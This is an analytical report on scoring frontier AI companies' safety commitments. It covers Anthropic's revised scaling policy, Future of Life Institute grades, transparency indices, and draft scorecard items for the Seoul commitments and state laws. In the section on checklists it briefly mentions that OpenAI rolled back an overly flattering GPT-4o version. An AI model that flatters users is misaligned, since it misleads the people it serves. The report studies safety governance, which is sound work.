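Anthropic explained its most important revision. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

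The Future of Life Institute's panel graded Anthropic on evidence up to 3 June 2026, after the change, and gave its safety framework a B-, the highest grade of the nine companies. Reviewers thought the framework was the most detailed and noted its provisions for outside reviews of risk reports. But one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute recommends that Anthropic reverse it.

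The B- shows that the panel still preferred Anthropic's framework to the others, but it doesn't rule out harm from the revision. Anthropic's overall grade doesn't reflect the lost promise either, since it was a C+ both before and after the revision. According to the institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises to pause, which may help explain why Anthropic kept its lead.

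A yes/no item on whether the company promises to pause regardless of what its competitors do would go from 1 to 0, and readers would see the change at once. The old score of 1 would have needed a note, though. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the update on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

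The change would probably not affect scores on the transparency index, which measures whether a company discloses its risk thresholds. A company can disclose them in full without promising to stop when a model crosses one.

SaferAI's 34% predates the new policy, and the newer B- will also go out of date as the policy changes. Anthropic issued version 3.3 on 26 May, a week before the institute's cut-off date, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a version 3.4 dated 8 July. Scorecards should print the version number next to the score. Anthropic's website has marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3, which make small revisions easy to check, but none for version 3.0.

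### What companies gain by improving

A company earns no credit on a yes/no item until it reaches the cut-off, and no further credit for improving beyond it. Suppose a company has ten practices, each at 40 on a quality scale of 0 to 100, and can improve them by a total of 20 points. If the cut-off is 50, adding two points to each practice leaves the company's score at 0%, but adding ten points to each of two practices raises it to 20%.

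A score that followed quality exactly would rise by two points either way. SaferAI's scale is somewhere in between, since a company's score still rises only when it reaches the next level, but the scale has more levels.

Yes/no indicators and graded scales also differ in how much one improvement adds to a company's total score. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows that Anthropic got a full point, worth 1% of the total, for naming its web crawler and explaining how it handles websites' opt-out instructions. In SaferAI's ratings, moving from 25% to 50% on a criterion of average weight adds about 0.4 points to the overall score, and going from nothing to a bare mention adds about 0.15.

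Such small gains may not be worth the legal risk to a company. Specific promises tend to earn higher levels, but they are easier to break, and California can fine a company for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but argue that frameworks are supposed to make companies accountable.

In the 2025 transparency index, companies' scores rose by an average of 9.71 points after they saw their draft scores, which is the best evidence of how companies respond to a scorecard. They gained about one point for every two disclosures they updated. Some of the rise came from corrections or clarifications of earlier answers rather than new disclosures, and a few scores changed because the team applied its criteria more consistently.

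Companies were plainly disclosing things to earn points, which is mostly good when an index measures disclosure. If a company publishes its energy use only to get a point, the public still learns how much energy it used. Model-weight security is an encouraging example. Only five of 16 companies earned any points for it in the White House study. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 disclosed enough to get the point, and Wan and colleagues say the index itself led some of them to do so. The two studies covered different companies and used different criteria, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

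The gains may not last, however. AI21 Labs gained the most during the response stage, but it had also stopped publishing its computing and energy figures. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put into the process. A company with staff to spare for several rounds of emails and meetings has an advantage over an equally open company without such staff.

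Working to the test is more worrying when the test scores promises, because a company can raise its score without changing anything it does. SaferAI publishes a suggested improvement for each of its 780 scores, and a company could copy these into its framework. G42 ranked third with a framework that SaferAI helped write. The company may have taken good advice on managing risk, or it may have known what the scorers wanted to read, and readers can't tell which from the text alone.

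Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to submit reports to the 2025 index, and the team didn't score them. One company that declined said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a business that sells mainly to other businesses, though the top three companies in the index also sell mainly to businesses.

Among the companies the index scored, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum ranked fourth to eighth. Wan and colleagues suspect that these large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last with 14 points, were apparently not concerned about ranking low.

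## Combining the two formats for the Seoul commitments

A scorecard can use different formats for different promises. Scorers can grade only the companies that pass a yes/no test, calculate a level from several yes/no answers, or collect facts and let experts grade them.

### A yes/no gate followed by a grade

For the Seoul commitments, the obvious gate is whether a company has published a safety framework. SaferAI in effect applies this gate, because it grades only companies with a framework. A gate makes it clear whether a company has a poor document or none. It also saves scorers from applying 65 criteria to a company that has published nothing.

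The gate's weak point is its cut-off. IBM and Samsung have each published something, so whether they get a grade depends on the wording of one question. The gate can also distort averages. If the company with the worst framework withdrew it, the average grade would rise even though the industry had become less accountable. Scorers should always publish the share of companies that passed the gate next to the average grade.

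A gate should block only the items that depend on it. A company with no framework can still assess its models before release, as commitment I requires, and should get credit for that.

### A level calculated from yes/no answers

A scorer can also answer a fixed set of yes/no questions and use a written rule to turn the answers into a level. Two scorers who agree on the answers will then agree on the level. SaferAI's checklists don't guarantee this, because the scorer still has to choose the level that fits best.

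The scorers still have to agree on the answers. In the 2025 transparency index, they agreed on 89.4% of items. If a level depended on four such items and the disagreements were independent, two scorers would agree on all four only 64% of the time. They would agree on the level more often, since some disagreements don't change it.

Checklists also favour companies that answer in the expected form. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies which of five emergency measures they had in place, such as a tested ability to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. Z.ai ticked all five. OpenAI ticked none and instead wrote an explanation, which mentioned that it had rolled back an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. Anthropic sent links to its policies. A scale that counted ticks would put Z.ai at the top and the other two at the bottom, although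 OpenAI described a real rollback and Z.ai only ticked boxes. Scorers therefore have to read the explanations and decide which boxes they justify.

### Facts for a panel to grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* separates finding the facts from judging them. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Existential safety covers companies' plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

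An indicator in this index is an unscored set of facts about each company. Some facts are yes/no, such as whether a company has signed the EU Code of Practice. Others are test results. On HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark that measures how well models avoid harmful answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.97 out of 1 and Mistral's Large 3 scored 0.67. Many indicators are short descriptions of a company's policy.

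The institute's staff put these facts into a grading sheet for each domain, with the companies side by side. They added summaries of the relevant Chinese, European and US state rules as background, but reviewers didn't have to grade against them. On 3 June 2026, the institute gave the sheets and the survey answers to its seven reviewers.

Reviewers graded only the domains they had expertise in, using a short description of each level. For safety frameworks, an A requires a comprehensive framework with clear thresholds, mitigations and governance. A C means a basic framework that lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance, and an F means no credible framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers "assigned grades across 37 indicators", but each reviewer gave a company at most six grades. The institute converted the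 letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
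| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

Among the eight companies in both editions, only Meta's score rose, and the average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. But the indicators had changed too, as had the Future of Life Institute's panel. Two of its eight reviewers from Winter 2025 left and one joined.

Meta also returned the survey in 2026 and xAI didn't, the reverse of the previous edition. Returning the survey is one of the ten information-sharing indicators. In that domain, Meta rose from a D- to a D+ and xAI fell from a C to a D.

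Anthropic's overall score barely changed, but its grades fell in two domains, risk assessment and information sharing, and rose in the other four. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- in the first edition published after the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Reviewers may have credited additions such as risk reports every three to six months, but the grade alone doesn't show how they weighed these against the dropped promise.

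#### Where the panel design fails

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C came from close agreement or from a mix of high and low grades. The reviewers' comments show that they differed. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers.

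One reviewer can change a company's overall grade. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one raised a company's grade there by a full letter, the company's overall score would rise by 0.024, which is more than the 0.02 by which OpenAI missed a C+. Publishing the range of grades for each domain would let readers see how much the reviewers disagreed without naming them.

Reviewers can also give credit that a yes/no gate would have blocked. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has published one. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers raised these grades because both companies have dedicated safety teams. A safety team isn't evidence about a framework, though it may reflect well on the company. xAI, which has a framework, got a D, only one step higher.

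Mistakes in the sheets can carry over into the grades. One information-sharing indicator lists whether each company has signed the Seoul commitments, published a framework and implemented it. The sheet lists Google DeepMind's implementation as "in progress", but the company said in the survey that its framework was fully implemented. The institute may have had a reason to doubt that answer, but it didn't give one in the sheet. Reviewers who compared the sheet with the survey could have noticed the difference.

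### A format for each commitment

The Seoul text contains a promise with a deadline, several promises to explain something, and promises about internal conduct. The table lists a suggested format for each part.

| Part of the text | Format | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework by the Paris summit | Yes/no | A document and a date settle it |
| I. Assess risks | Yes/no for each model, plus a panel grade | Anyone can check for a published assessment, but judging the tests takes expertise |
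| II. Set thresholds | Levels | A threshold can be anything from a vague phrase to a test with a pass mark |
| III. Explain mitigations | Levels | Explanations vary widely in detail |
| IV. Act when a model reaches a threshold | Yes/no for the promise to stop, levels for the process | A promise can be firm even if the process is vague |
| V. Keep investing | Yes, no or "cannot be determined" | Companies rarely publish comparable spending figures |
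| VI. Adhere to I–V | Yes/no for assigned roles, three answers for adherence and resources | Roles are often public, but budgets aren't |
| VII. Be transparent | Yes/no with dates, three answers for private sharing | Outsiders can't see what a company tells its government |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Yes/no | The promise is only to explain |

The item for commitment I has to define deployment. The commitment requires an assessment before deployment but doesn't specify whether internal use counts as deployment or whether outsiders have to be involved. Meta said that outside tests of its Muse Spark model finished before broad internal use, while OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished work on GPT-5.5 only after broad internal use had begun. OpenAI could pass or fail depending on how the scorer settles these two points.

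For commitments II and III, the scorer has to decide which document to grade. Anthropic now has two. In its Frontier Compliance Framework, it counts harm as large-scale if a single incident kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it reserves the word "catastrophic" for far more extreme outcomes, such as threats to human existence. The safest choice would be to grade both documents and publish the results separately, because a combined grade could credit Anthropic for a precise definition that doesn't apply to its main policy.

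In the text kept by AGORA, the promise to stop in commitment IV has no exception for what competitors do. A yes/no item should therefore require a promise with no such exception. OpenAI promises to halt development at its Critical threshold, but warns that it "may adjust its requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would probably get a 0 on this item, and a note should explain why. A separate item covers whether a company keeps its promise, and it stays at "not yet tested" until a model crosses the threshold.

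Commitment V is hard to score even when a company publishes numbers. Z.ai reported a safety team of more than ten technical staff, and OpenAI committed $7.5 million to an outside fund for alignment research. Neither figure shows that the company continually invests in its own risk assessments. A reasonable rule would be to score a yes only when a company publishes comparable figures for two years in a row.

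Commitment VIII is unusually easy to meet. Companies promise to explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", so a company that says nobody is involved has kept the promise. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. That disclosure would arguably earn it credit for the part on risk assessment, even though it has no framework. A grade for how much outsiders do would be more informative, but it would measure something the companies didn't promise.

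The unnumbered list of best practices covers the same eight subjects as the White House commitments. Scorers could therefore adapt the yes/no indicators that Wang and colleagues have already tested.

### Three items in full

These are drafts, and a scorer should try them on a few companies before using them.

#### A yes/no item: publishing on time

- **Question:** Had the company published a safety framework by the end of 10 February 2025, the first day of the Paris summit?
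- **1:** By that date, the public could read a company policy, already in force, on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models.
- **0:** The company had published nothing, only a draft, or only a document on other subjects, such as general AI governance.
- **Evidence:** A link to the policy and a dated archive copy.
- **Note:** Print the signing date next to the answer for companies that joined in February 2025.

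xAI and Nvidia both get a 0 here, but they would get a 1 on a companion item that asks whether the company has a framework on the day of scoring.

#### A levels item: thresholds

The scorer applies this item separately to each risk on a fixed list, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

| Level | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | No threshold for this risk |
| 1 | A threshold, but no firm commitment to check models against it |
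| 2 | A threshold and a commitment to check every frontier model against it |
| 3 | Everything in level 2, plus the test and the result that count as crossing the threshold |
| 4 | Everything in level 3, plus an explanation of how the company chose the threshold and an example of an intolerable situation |

Each step is a yes/no question, so the scorer never has to decide what "partially" means. The extra requirements for level 4 come from the Seoul text. A company that explained its threshold carefully but named no test would stay at level 2, which is a good reason to publish the separate answers as well as the level.

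OpenAI's threshold for biological risks, which depends on whether a model gives meaningful help to a novice, would probably reach level 2. xAI's rule that a model must lie less than half the time on MASK would probably reach level 3, but few experts would conclude that xAI has the better safeguard. A panel should therefore grade separately whether each threshold would catch a dangerous model before release, and the scorecard should show that grade next to the level.

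#### A three-answer item: resources

- **Question:** Over the past year, did the people who carry out the company's framework have enough staff, money and computing power?
- **Yes:** An independent reviewer with access to staff and budgets reported that they did.
- **No:** Such a reviewer reported that they didn't, or the company admitted it.
- **Cannot be determined:** Anything else, including a promise of resources in the framework.

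Meta promises in its framework that its Director of Alignment and Risk will have sufficient human, financial and computational resources. This promise isn't evidence that the director has them, so the answer is "cannot be determined". Most companies would probably get the same answer today. The Future of Life Institute avoided a similar problem by leaving out spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. Keeping the item on resources, however, shows readers what nobody outside the company can check.

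The third answer, for items that the scorer can't determine, also complicates the total. Suppose a company has 12 yeses, four noes and four undetermined items. It scores 75% if the scorer leaves those four out, 60% if they count as noes and 80% if they count as yeses. Publishing the 60–80% range is better than publishing 75% alone, since a company could otherwise raise its score by hiding evidence of a failure.

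### Legal duties

Several state laws now cover the same topics as the Seoul commitments. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

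The EU Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU AI Act that have applied since August 2025. The Future of Life Institute explains that the code fills the gap until the EU adopts formal standards, in August 2027 or later. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

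A regulator or court eventually has to find that a company either broke a rule or didn't. That favours duties with a clear cut-off, and each of these texts has some. But each also has duties that require judgement:

| Law or code | Clear cut-off | Requires judgement |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a transparency report no later than the deployment of a new frontier model | Update the framework "as appropriate" |
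| New York RAISE Act | Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours | Decide when the facts support a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred |
| Illinois SB 315 | Hire an independent auditor every year | Choose an auditor with "demonstrated competence" |
| EU Code of Practice | Keep safety records for at least ten years | Use evaluations that are at least "state-of-the-art" |

The clear duties can settle questions that the Seoul text leaves open. xAI published the model card for Grok 4.5 five days after launch. Someone scoring the Seoul commitments can only record the delay, because commitment VII sets no deadline for individual models. Under California law, the same delay could be a violation if Grok 4.5 counts as a new frontier model and xAI hadn't already published the required information elsewhere.

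For duties such as "state-of-the-art" evaluations, the final answer is still yes or no, but someone first has to judge how good the tests were. A graded audit would help. An auditor could report that a company's biological tests were excellent and its cyber tests weak, and the regulator could then decide whether the weak ones broke the rule. Illinois requires an audit of compliance, so its auditors will probably give a yes or no on each duty. They could also rate how serious each shortfall is, so the company would know what to fix first.

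The three state laws also offer a starting point for defining "severe risks". They count a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A Seoul scorer could require frameworks to cover harms of that size and larger. OpenAI's definition would not meet this requirement because it starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

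A 0 or 1 on a Seoul scorecard still doesn't establish whether a company has complied with the law. New York's duties, for instance, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which probably excludes some of the smaller signatories. A company can also obey California's law and miss part of commitment IV, because the law requires it to describe its thresholds but not to promise to stop at them.
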